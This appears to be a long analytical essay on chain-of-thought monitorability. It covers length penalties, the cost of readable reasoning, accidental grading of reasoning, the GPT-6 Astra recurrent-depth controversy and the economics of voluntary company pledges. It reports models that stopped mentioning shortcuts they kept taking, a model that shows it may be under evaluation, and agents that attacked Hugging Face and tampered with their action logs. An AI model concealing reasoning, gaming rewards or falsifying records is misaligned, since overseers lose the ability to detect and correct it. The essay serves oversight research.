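A company can cut the cost of written reasoning without a new design by getting an ordinary Transformer to write less. The remaining text still looks like English, so customers have little reason to notice the change. The information a monitor loses depends on which words the model leaves out.

### How developers shorten reasoning

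The easiest way to shorten written reasoning is to let customers choose how much the model reasons. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that the GPT-5.6 models OpenAI released in July 2026 came in three sizes, each with roughly five or six levels of reasoning effort. A customer who chooses a low level to save money also leaves a monitor less to read, even if no one was thinking about monitoring.

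A developer can also train a model to be brief, for instance with a *length penalty*, which reduces the reward for long answers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used one on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and a correct attempt normally earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The penalty applies only if all eight are correct. An attempt longer than the median then earns

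reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

and the shorter ones keep the full reward. If the median is 600 tokens and the longest attempt has 1,000, an attempt of 700 tokens earns 0.75 and the longest earns nothing. As the model's answers get shorter the median falls too, so the pressure continues. Limiting the penalty to questions the model answers reliably ought to protect its accuracy.

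### What a length penalty removes

Anwar and colleagues trained the model this way on graduate-level science questions. Another model then gave its reasoning two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether a person could follow the text and one for whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a text has to do well on both to score highly. For example, a text rated 4 for clarity and 3 for completeness scores √(4 × 3) ≈ 3.46.

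| | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning length, science (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Monitorability score, science | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Correct answers, science | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Monitorability score, competition mathematics | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Correct answers, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The model wrote two-thirds less text on science questions, and its monitorability fell by only 0.31 points. The omissions could still matter, since on a question about a hydrogen atom losing energy in two stages, the compressed reasoning kept only one of the three possible intermediate states.

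Accuracy suffered more, especially in mathematics, where it fell by 19 percentage points even though the penalty had been applied only to science questions. The model had apparently learned to be brief in general, even on problems that needed more working. A company that shortened its model's reasoning this much would probably notice lower test scores before anyone complained about monitoring. That gives it a selfish reason to stop, but only as long as the model needs the written reasoning to answer correctly.

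In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott, Wei and colleagues trained a reasoning model with different incentives, including length penalties, and tested whether a monitor could use its written reasoning to predict a key fact behind its answer. After they adjusted for changes in accuracy, length penalties had no consistent effect on how well the monitor could do this.

The two results are compatible. One study measured how complete the reasoning was, and the other measured whether a monitor could recover one particular fact, which may still be possible when much of the reasoning is missing. A length penalty also does little harm while the model can satisfy it by dropping filler. It does more harm once the model can shorten its reasoning only by skipping steps or abbreviating them until nobody can tell what they mean. When that happens depends on the task and the strength of the penalty.

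Broader testing by OpenAI suggests that length does generally help. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind the company's December 2025 study, measured monitorability as

share of cases with the property that the monitor catches × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Across 24 test environments, monitors tended to score higher when models wrote longer chains of thought. Scores were generally quite low when the monitor saw only short reasoning, or only the model's actions and final answers. The paper lists length penalties among several reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

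### What readable reasoning costs

DeepSeek made an early measurement of the monitorability tax when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, based on the share of words in that language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the result. The reward did nothing to make the reasoning more complete.

The compression experiment gives a rough estimate of the cost of keeping the full reasoning. On a typical science question, the original model wrote 681 tokens, about three times as many as the compressed one's 230. If a company answered 100 million such questions a day at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the full reasoning would cost $681,000 a day and the compressed reasoning $230,000, a difference of $451,000.

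Not all of that is a monitorability tax. The full reasoning also gives about six million more correct answers a day, at a little over seven cents each, and a customer with hard scientific questions might gladly pay that. If a later model could give the same answers with 230 tokens, the whole $451,000 would be the price of readability. (The estimate treats the median question as the average one. In practice, a few very long chains of thought can make up much of the bill.)

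The first section's example of the tax, using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, comes from a December 2025 study by OpenAI. The company trained a family of models whose amounts of initial training differed by a factor of about 100. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal scores on mathematics, science and programming.

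The smaller model uses less computation per token but has to write more tokens. If each of its tokens takes a quarter of the computation, it uses more in total once it writes more than four times as many. In OpenAI's comparison, the smaller model did use more in total. A company could have used the same extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer, which would have produced slightly better answers that were harder to monitor. The tax is the small loss in capability from choosing the smaller model instead.

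The comparison has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The test questions resembled the training tasks. OpenAI also left out customers' waiting time, which may matter as much to them as the price.

OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in response. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The reasoning helped the monitor more than the models' replies to the follow-up did. A company may be able to save computation by keeping ordinary answers short and asking follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious, though OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary.

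### Training that changes the text by accident

After OpenAI's 2025 experiment, in which a penalised model kept cheating without writing about it, the company advised developers to grade only a model's outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that grading only outputs can still make the reasoning hide misbehaviour. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too.

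The researchers devised a remedy for each problem. Together, the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so keeping the written reasoning monitorable did not require worse results in this case.

Developers have also graded the reasoning itself by mistake. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any released model, that also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

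If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as their signs, they would have grown from 100 to 126 over the run, and the number the model didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to about 46. A company that monitored only the text would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

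Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar mistakes in training released models. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed written reasoning to the reward program in about 8% of the reward-training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that it had graded reasoning during part of the training for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It detected no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

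Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence, was mostly favourable and said the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The result may differ from Google's because of how much of the training the penalty affected and how directly it related to misbehaviour. Nobody chose to make these models less readable, and saving money played no part, except that careful checks on a training system take staff time, which a company in a hurry may spend elsewhere.

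### Whether better models will write less of their reasoning down

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that monitorability had not fallen noticeably during two of the company's largest runs of reward training, and that it had risen in the early stages. They saw no particular reason to worry about the trends up to that point. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* later found that the early improvement depended strongly on the training data and did not always occur.

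In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not correct it.

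These harmless tasks matter because a model that cannot keep its reasoning in lower case probably cannot disguise a plan in it either. OpenAI acknowledges that obeying a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what it wants to measure. The range also leaves out at least one high-scoring model. Cheng pointed out in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, had stronger control over its reasoning than any other current model.

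Shortening a model's reasoning can also raise controllability. In the compression experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 3.2% to 9.1%. Shorter reasoning has fewer chances to break an instruction, but after the researchers adjusted for length, the share was still 6.1%, nearly double the original.

By late 2026 OpenAI had become more pessimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, studied four stages and ingredients of model development. It used two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model performs when it isn't allowed to write any reasoning.

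| What the developer changes | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) | Models that predict text better also reason better without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that other models generated | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as companies scale them up. It also called both proxies imperfect. They measure what a model can do, and a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Low scores are therefore reassuring, but high scores show only that one safeguard, the model's need to write out its reasoning, is gone.

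The finding on reinforcement learning appears to conflict with the company's work from March, in which controllability fell more than tenfold as researchers trained a small model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Both results could be true, because the finding only says what "can" happen. The effect may depend on what is rewarded, since training a model to follow instructions could plausibly carry over to instructions about its reasoning, while training on mathematics would not.

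The result on pretraining is the hardest to address. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers have tried to lower perplexity for as long as language models have existed, because lower perplexity correlates with better performance at nearly everything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that it also correlates closely with the ability to work without written reasoning, and called on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

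This makes compression more tempting. In the science experiment, the length penalty greatly reduced the model's accuracy because the model still needed many of the steps it had stopped writing. A model that can do more of those steps internally would lose less accuracy, so its developer could cut more text before test scores fell noticeably. Better prediction could therefore weaken the main commercial reason for keeping long reasoning, even if no one changed the models' design.

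The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported a similar trend. When it tests models before release, it tracks the properties that make them monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on 2 December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training monitorability back

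Developers may be able to restore some of the lost readability. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor interprets its reasoning correctly, but MacDermott and colleagues found that this gave only limited and inconsistent gains. The method also requires developers to know in advance what the monitor should look for.

Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor at all. The model answers a question several times. The training program takes one of the outputs and calculates how probable it is after the reasoning that led to it, and how probable it is on average after all the attempts' reasoning:

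reward = log (probability after its own reasoning / average probability after every attempt's reasoning)

The program then divides this by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. These four probabilities average 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log (0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If the reasoning is so vague that the output is equally probable after all four attempts, the reward is log 1 = 0. Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model cannot do well just by improving those that are already informative.

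A model could collect this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, the researchers penalised the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, as it would if it gave old words new meanings. With the penalty, the compressed model's accuracy on the science questions was 47%, and its reasoning averaged 515 tokens. Without it, accuracy fell to 27% and the average grew to 1,931 tokens.

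The training recovered 56% of the compressed model's lost monitorability on science questions. Median reasoning length rose from 230 tokens to 311, so about four-fifths of the saving remained. At the invented price used above, the longer reasoning would add $81,000 a day, compared with $451,000 for restoring the full reasoning. On competition mathematics, the training recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability, and accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still far below the original 77.9%.

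Rewarding the compressed model for writing more worked about as well, which suggests that much of what it had lost was length. Rewarding length was less effective in other settings, including a test of a smaller, uncompressed model on harmful requests. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. The researchers averaged the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing would score 50%. The new training raised the score from 64% to 75% and made the reasoning about a tenth shorter, while rewarding length lowered the score to 59%. The new training also made reasoning more informative in two models that the researchers had trained to conceal misbehaviour.

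Better monitoring therefore reduced running costs on those harmful requests, although the developer still has to pay for the extra training stage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a shorter account of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose making this stage a regular part of building a model.

More informative reasoning does not always help a monitor detect the property it is checking for. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which proposed this kind of reward earlier in the year, explains that the information a chain of thought carries about the whole output is only an upper limit on the information it carries about any one property of that output. A chain of thought could become much more informative about a program's wording without revealing any more about whether the program is safe. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether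 the gains would survive further training or last as models get better at reasoning without writing.

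## What AI companies promised about readable reasoning, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Before September 2026, AI companies had often said that readable reasoning was valuable but had made few promises about it. The difference began to matter that month, when critics accused OpenAI of crossing a red line with its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### What the researchers recommended

The critics pointed to the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as academics, independent researchers and members of the UK government's AI Security Institute. They signed as individuals, and their listed affiliations didn't commit their employers to anything. The paper was easy to mistake for an industry agreement because rivals seldom publish together.

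The paper's main request was also mild. It asked developers to "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability", where CoT stands for chain of thought. In practice, this meant measuring monitorability, publishing the results with each new model, and taking them into account in decisions about training and release. The paper warned that a model designed to reason in internal numbers might not need to write out its thoughts at all. It asked developers to weigh that loss, but not to rule out such designs.

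Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice has since turned one of these requests, the request to report monitorability, into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

### What companies said in their own names

The nearest thing to a joint company position is the January 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. It recommends research into monitorability and standards for measuring it, and warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. It sets no minimum level of monitorability. It also describes several of its recommendations as considerations to weigh against many others, which may override them. For example, it says future research might show that process supervision, which means grading a model's reasoning as well as its answers, is the right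 approach even if it makes the reasoning less informative.

OpenAI has taken a firmer line on that practice. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". He says it hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from customers mainly to protect the text from pressure to look presentable, and only secondarily to stop rivals copying it. An outsider with access to the training records could tell whether OpenAI had broken the rule. The company accidentally broke it when training GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other models. But the rule covers only how OpenAI trains its models, and a company can follow it strictly while changing a model's design so that less of the reasoning is written out.

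OpenAI's other statements were goals. In December 2025 it called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible". It said accepting a monitorability tax might become necessary for safe deployment, but not how large a tax it would accept. It also planned to use its new tests to inform decisions about models and data. The following April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from those tests, and code for computing the scores, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The release was more useful to outsiders than another statement of support because it let other developers measure their models in the same way.

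Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2025 paper, and both companies have admitted to training mistakes that put pressure on written reasoning. Neither signing the paper nor admitting the mistakes is a promise to keep monitorability above a stated level.

None of the 2025 authors came from a Chinese developer, yet some Chinese companies have let outsiders read more of their models' reasoning than their American rivals have. When OpenAI compared its own models with others in 2025, it could include one from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, because both gave access to the full chain of thought. Publishing a model's weights is more lasting than a promise, because the company cannot later withdraw the chain of thought from people who have downloaded the model. But the company can still withhold the next model's reasoning, and even a fully visible chain of thought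 may be incomplete. In Anthropic's test, DeepSeek's R1 left out most of the hints that swayed it.

### What companies disclose

Davies and Bearman used four indicators to audit what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. Two concern the reasoning itself. Naturalness is whether it reads like ordinary language, and faithfulness is whether it reflects what produced the answer. The other two concern the monitor. Detection is how much misbehaviour it catches, and uplift is how much reading the reasoning helps it.

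None of the three companies covered all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer. A company therefore can't easily argue that any of the four is impossible to measure or too sensitive to publish. The gaps also make companies harder to compare.

### The report and the reply

The Astra case began on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It reported that OpenAI had improved the model with a technique that would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping. The report added that the effect was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself.

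Accounts of the commercial appeal differed, with The Information reporting better performance and Kahn emphasising lower computing costs. OpenAI's own tests soon showed that, at the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were substantially shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had mainly lowered its costs or improved the model's answers without knowing how much computation each token took.

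Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Like Pachocki, he co-wrote the 2025 paper.

Pachocki replied on X within hours. He wrote that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

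A model twice as deep as GPT-4 is roughly what one would have expected in 2026 without any looping. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary models to double in about that time. If the figure is right, OpenAI had not moved most of Astra's reasoning out of the text. Nobody outside the company could check it, because OpenAI has not published the design of either model.

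The reply changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true. He called the clarification great news because the change seemed to be only a minor increase in depth, but he still wanted companies to go no further.

Larsen's first reaction came partly from a forecast he had helped write. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he, Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain's automated researchers add a second channel, called "neuralese recurrence and memory", to its model's written scratchpad. It carries far more information than the text does, in numbers that people can't read. Larsen and his co-authors expected companies to adopt something like it once they could overcome the inefficiency of training such models.

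On Pachocki's account, Astra did not fulfill this part of the forecast, though when the story broke it looked as if the forecast had come true six months early. In the scenario, the hidden channel carries information from one token to the next, so an unwritten chain of reasoning can grow for as long as the model keeps working. A loop within a single pass, however, still ends in a written token.

### What the system card disclosed

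OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The accompanying safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's much shorter *Safety overview* (2026) listed this decrease among the most important things to know about the launch and called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program".

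In tests that did not push Astra to conceal anything, most of the decline came from its shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when Astra wrote more, though not in every test. A monitor given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but a monitor given both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

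OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of reasoning inside unrelated text, so if a harmful task needs extended written reasoning, a monitor should still have a good chance of seeing it. But in tests before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found that fewer tasks needed such reasoning than before.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems it could solve without written steps, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
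| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (the institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Followed such an instruction in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row gives the difficulty at which each model succeeded half the time. The institute warned that it had little time for testing and that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. The gap was still large three months later. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model the institute had tested.

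The institute made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability because it had not been able to test the model on long tasks that involve tools. It could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but the reasoning was more compressed than before and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

Some outside evaluators had trouble getting access to the models' reasoning. The institute also relied on summaries of the reasoning for some of its work, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought. Neither problem was related to recurrent depth, and OpenAI could fix both without changing the model.

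OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing Astra anyway. In its tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. The company had also extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". OpenAI is therefore willing to pay for some oversight, although its monitors have less to read with Astra.

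The evidence that Astra behaved better also has a weakness. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, the model wrote in about half of Apollo's test runs that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

### Did recurrent depth cause the fall?

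Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI by then and said the company attributed the fall mainly to a jump in intelligence. He said OpenAI did not believe that a change in architecture, or training that directly targeted the reasoning, was responsible.

The system card makes a narrower claim. In it, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain why Astra had become better at controlling its own chain of thought. This claim does not cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which extra passes through the layers should improve. OpenAI also found that the two abilities tended to rise together, so it is hard to rule out the architecture as a cause of one without considering the other.

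Pachocki's essay, published three days after the release, gave three reasons why the company's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and recurrence was not among them. Models now mix reasoning with using tools and talking to people or other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. That supervision can indirectly shape the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even without written reasoning.

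Several findings support OpenAI's reading. A doubling of depth since GPT-4 is modest, and other models also show the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Taylor and colleagues recall that in May 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI had reported on Astra's design, the AI Security Institute published a paper on how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December the institute had also found that recent models in general were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

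But greater capability may not be the whole explanation. Astra's result without written steps was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two models were released a few months apart. In OpenAI's March study, reinforcement learning had made a small model worse at controlling its reasoning, but Astra's control increased during the same kind of training. In September, the company was still investigating why. When OpenAI listed architecture among the causes in November, it did not specify in its summary whether that included Astra's recurrence.

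Greater capability probably caused most of the damage, with recurrence adding to it. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one with the loops and one without, would show how much recurrence added, but only OpenAI could train such a pair for Astra.

If OpenAI is right, the news is worse in one respect. A company can choose not to loop its layers, and its rivals can agree to do the same, but it can hardly stop making its models better at predicting text.

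### A red line or a precedent

On 2 September, Marcus (2026) accused OpenAI in *Red Alert* of being poised to cross a "safety redline", and cited the 2025 paper in support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

This overstates what anyone had promised. The 2025 paper recommended that developers consider monitorability, and OpenAI could reply that it had done so by limiting the depth. OpenAI also published test results with the model, as the paper had recommended. The red line was an unwritten norm. Safety researchers widely expected that no leading company would take even a small step toward latent reasoning to improve performance. An unwritten norm can still restrain companies, but they may disagree about what it forbids. Several OpenAI researchers who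 defended Astra strongly opposed "neuralese" but did not count a small amount of looping within a pass as neuralese.

The concern about precedent is more persuasive, and it applies whether or not Astra is hard to monitor. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed shared it. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI stopped here, other companies might not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not very worried about twice GPT-4's number of effective layers, but was worried about a slide toward many loops.

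Loops may also be easier to extend than ordinary depth, because a developer can run the same layers for more rounds, as with Huginn, instead of adding and training new ones. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence. Whether this would improve Astra depends on how OpenAI trained it, since a looped network does not automatically keep improving beyond the number of rounds used in training.

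All this was more alarming because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. There were many agents, and some had tampered with the records of their actions, so logs alone could not establish what had happened. The investigators used the reasoning to help work out what the agents were trying to do and which records to distrust. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that moving away from readable reasoning after such an incident would be "the wrong direction".

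### The pledge, and what followed

The system card comes closest to a company commitment on monitorability. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in its training.

OpenAI did not state the limit. If a monitor caught 90% of one kind of misbehaviour today and 70% with the next model, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had kept its word, because the limit might be 80% or 50%. The score would also depend on which tests OpenAI chose and how good a monitor it used. Even a fall past the limit would be acceptable under the pledge if the company decided it had found another way to demonstrate good behaviour.

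The pledge is also about monitoring in general. OpenAI said it could maintain monitorability by examining a model's internal numbers, or through "confessions", in which the model reports its own misconduct. It could therefore keep the pledge while giving up readable reasoning. That might be sensible if the other methods worked equally well, but people outside the company would find it harder to use methods that depend on the model's internals.

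Pachocki's essay went further than the pledge. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also called for turning companies' safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. This is an unusual request from the chief scientist of the company that had just released the model, and it suggests that he did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

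Others at OpenAI wanted an agreement between companies. Korbak hoped that they would jointly commit never to train a leading model that was recurrent in the full sense or otherwise unmonitorable, and his colleague Micah Carroll argued that agreeing on shared limits was in everyone's interest. These were personal appeals, much like the 2025 paper. Joshua Achiam, another researcher at the company, publicly disagreed, arguing that chains of thought were too fragile to build a safety strategy on.

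In September, OpenAI had promised to share more about its approach in the coming months. Its main follow-up was the November study, whose summary covered causes but gave no limit. Korbak had left the company by then.

Its rivals also mainly contributed disclosures. In October, Google published the results of accidentally penalising written reasoning. In early December, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that its tools for translating a model's internal numbers into text were not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

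*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the AI Security Institute's December findings on models from more than one company. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself.

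## Whether voluntary promises hold when breaking them pays

A company that promises to keep its models' reasoning readable gives up whatever a less readable design would have saved or earned, and no court will enforce the promise. The company may still keep it if breaking it would cost more later than it brings in now. Economists study such situations as *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did.

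### A model of the choice

Suppose several AI companies have promised one another to keep written reasoning above some standard, and each decides every month whether to keep the promise. The more profitable choice for each company depends on four quantities.

- *g* is the extra profit it makes each month by breaking the promise while the others keep it. This is the monitorability tax it escapes.
- *T* is the number of months before anyone finds out.
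- *L* is how far its monthly profit then falls below what it would have earned if everyone had kept the promise, because rivals follow, customers leave or regulators step in.
- δ is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives a month from now. It is less than 1.

Keeping the promise pays if the gain before detection is smaller than the loss afterwards:

*g*(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹) < *L*(δᵀ + δᵀ⁺¹ + …)

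Adding up both series and rearranging gives a shorter test:

δᵀ > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the test works. They are based on a δ of 0.97 and an *L* of $10 million a month.

| Monthly gain from breaking the promise | Time to detection | Total gain before detection | Total loss afterwards | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (small tax) | 3 months | $6 million | $304 million | Keeping it |
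| $2 million (small tax) | 18 months | $28 million | $193 million | Keeping it |
| $20 million (large tax) | 3 months | $58 million | $304 million | Keeping it |
| $20 million (large tax) | 18 months | $281 million | $193 million | Breaking it |

Breaking the promise starts to benefit the company once it can hide the breach for a little over 13 months with the large tax, or almost five years with the small tax.

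These times are shorter for a less patient company. A company that expects the race to be decided soon cares less about profits after that, so its δ is lower. If δ is 0.9, the promise with the large tax holds if a breach is detected after three months, but not if detection takes four.

A vague promise is weaker because people may not agree that the company broke it. Let *p* be the chance that they do agree and react, and suppose that otherwise the company goes on collecting *g*. The test becomes

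*p* × δᵀ > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

In the third row of the table, *p* then has to be at least 73%. It would probably fall short of that for OpenAI's pledge in the Astra system card, which doesn't state its limit.

A hidden architecture makes *T* longer. Outsiders can notice that a model writes less, but they cannot count the loops inside it, and they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of Astra's depth. Rivals cannot count the loops either, so a company that suspects a competitor has already switched may switch too, even if the suspicion is wrong.

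Some companies have a private reason to keep their models readable. If monitoring helps a company catch faults in its own products, the company loses that benefit by breaking the promise, which reduces *g* by the same amount. Suppose the benefit is worth $15 million a month. The large tax then shrinks to $5 million, and keeping the promise pays even when detection takes 18 months. If the benefit exceeds the tax, the company needs no promise. The private reason lasts only until the company finds a cheaper way to catch the same faults.

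### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

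The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

The scores varied more by subject than the averages suggest. All 16 companies had published something about what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit only 17%.) Only two companies, Google and Inflection, showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources.

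This fits the model, since companies scored highest where keeping the promise cost them little or brought in business. But the study measured disclosure, so a score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish what the companies did, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A high score also does not show that the promise changed what a company did, because the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

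OpenAI made a much more precise promise in July 2023, when it said it would spend four years devoting 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise because they couldn't see how it used its computers.

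### The Seoul commitments and the clauses about rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each framework was to define the levels at which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

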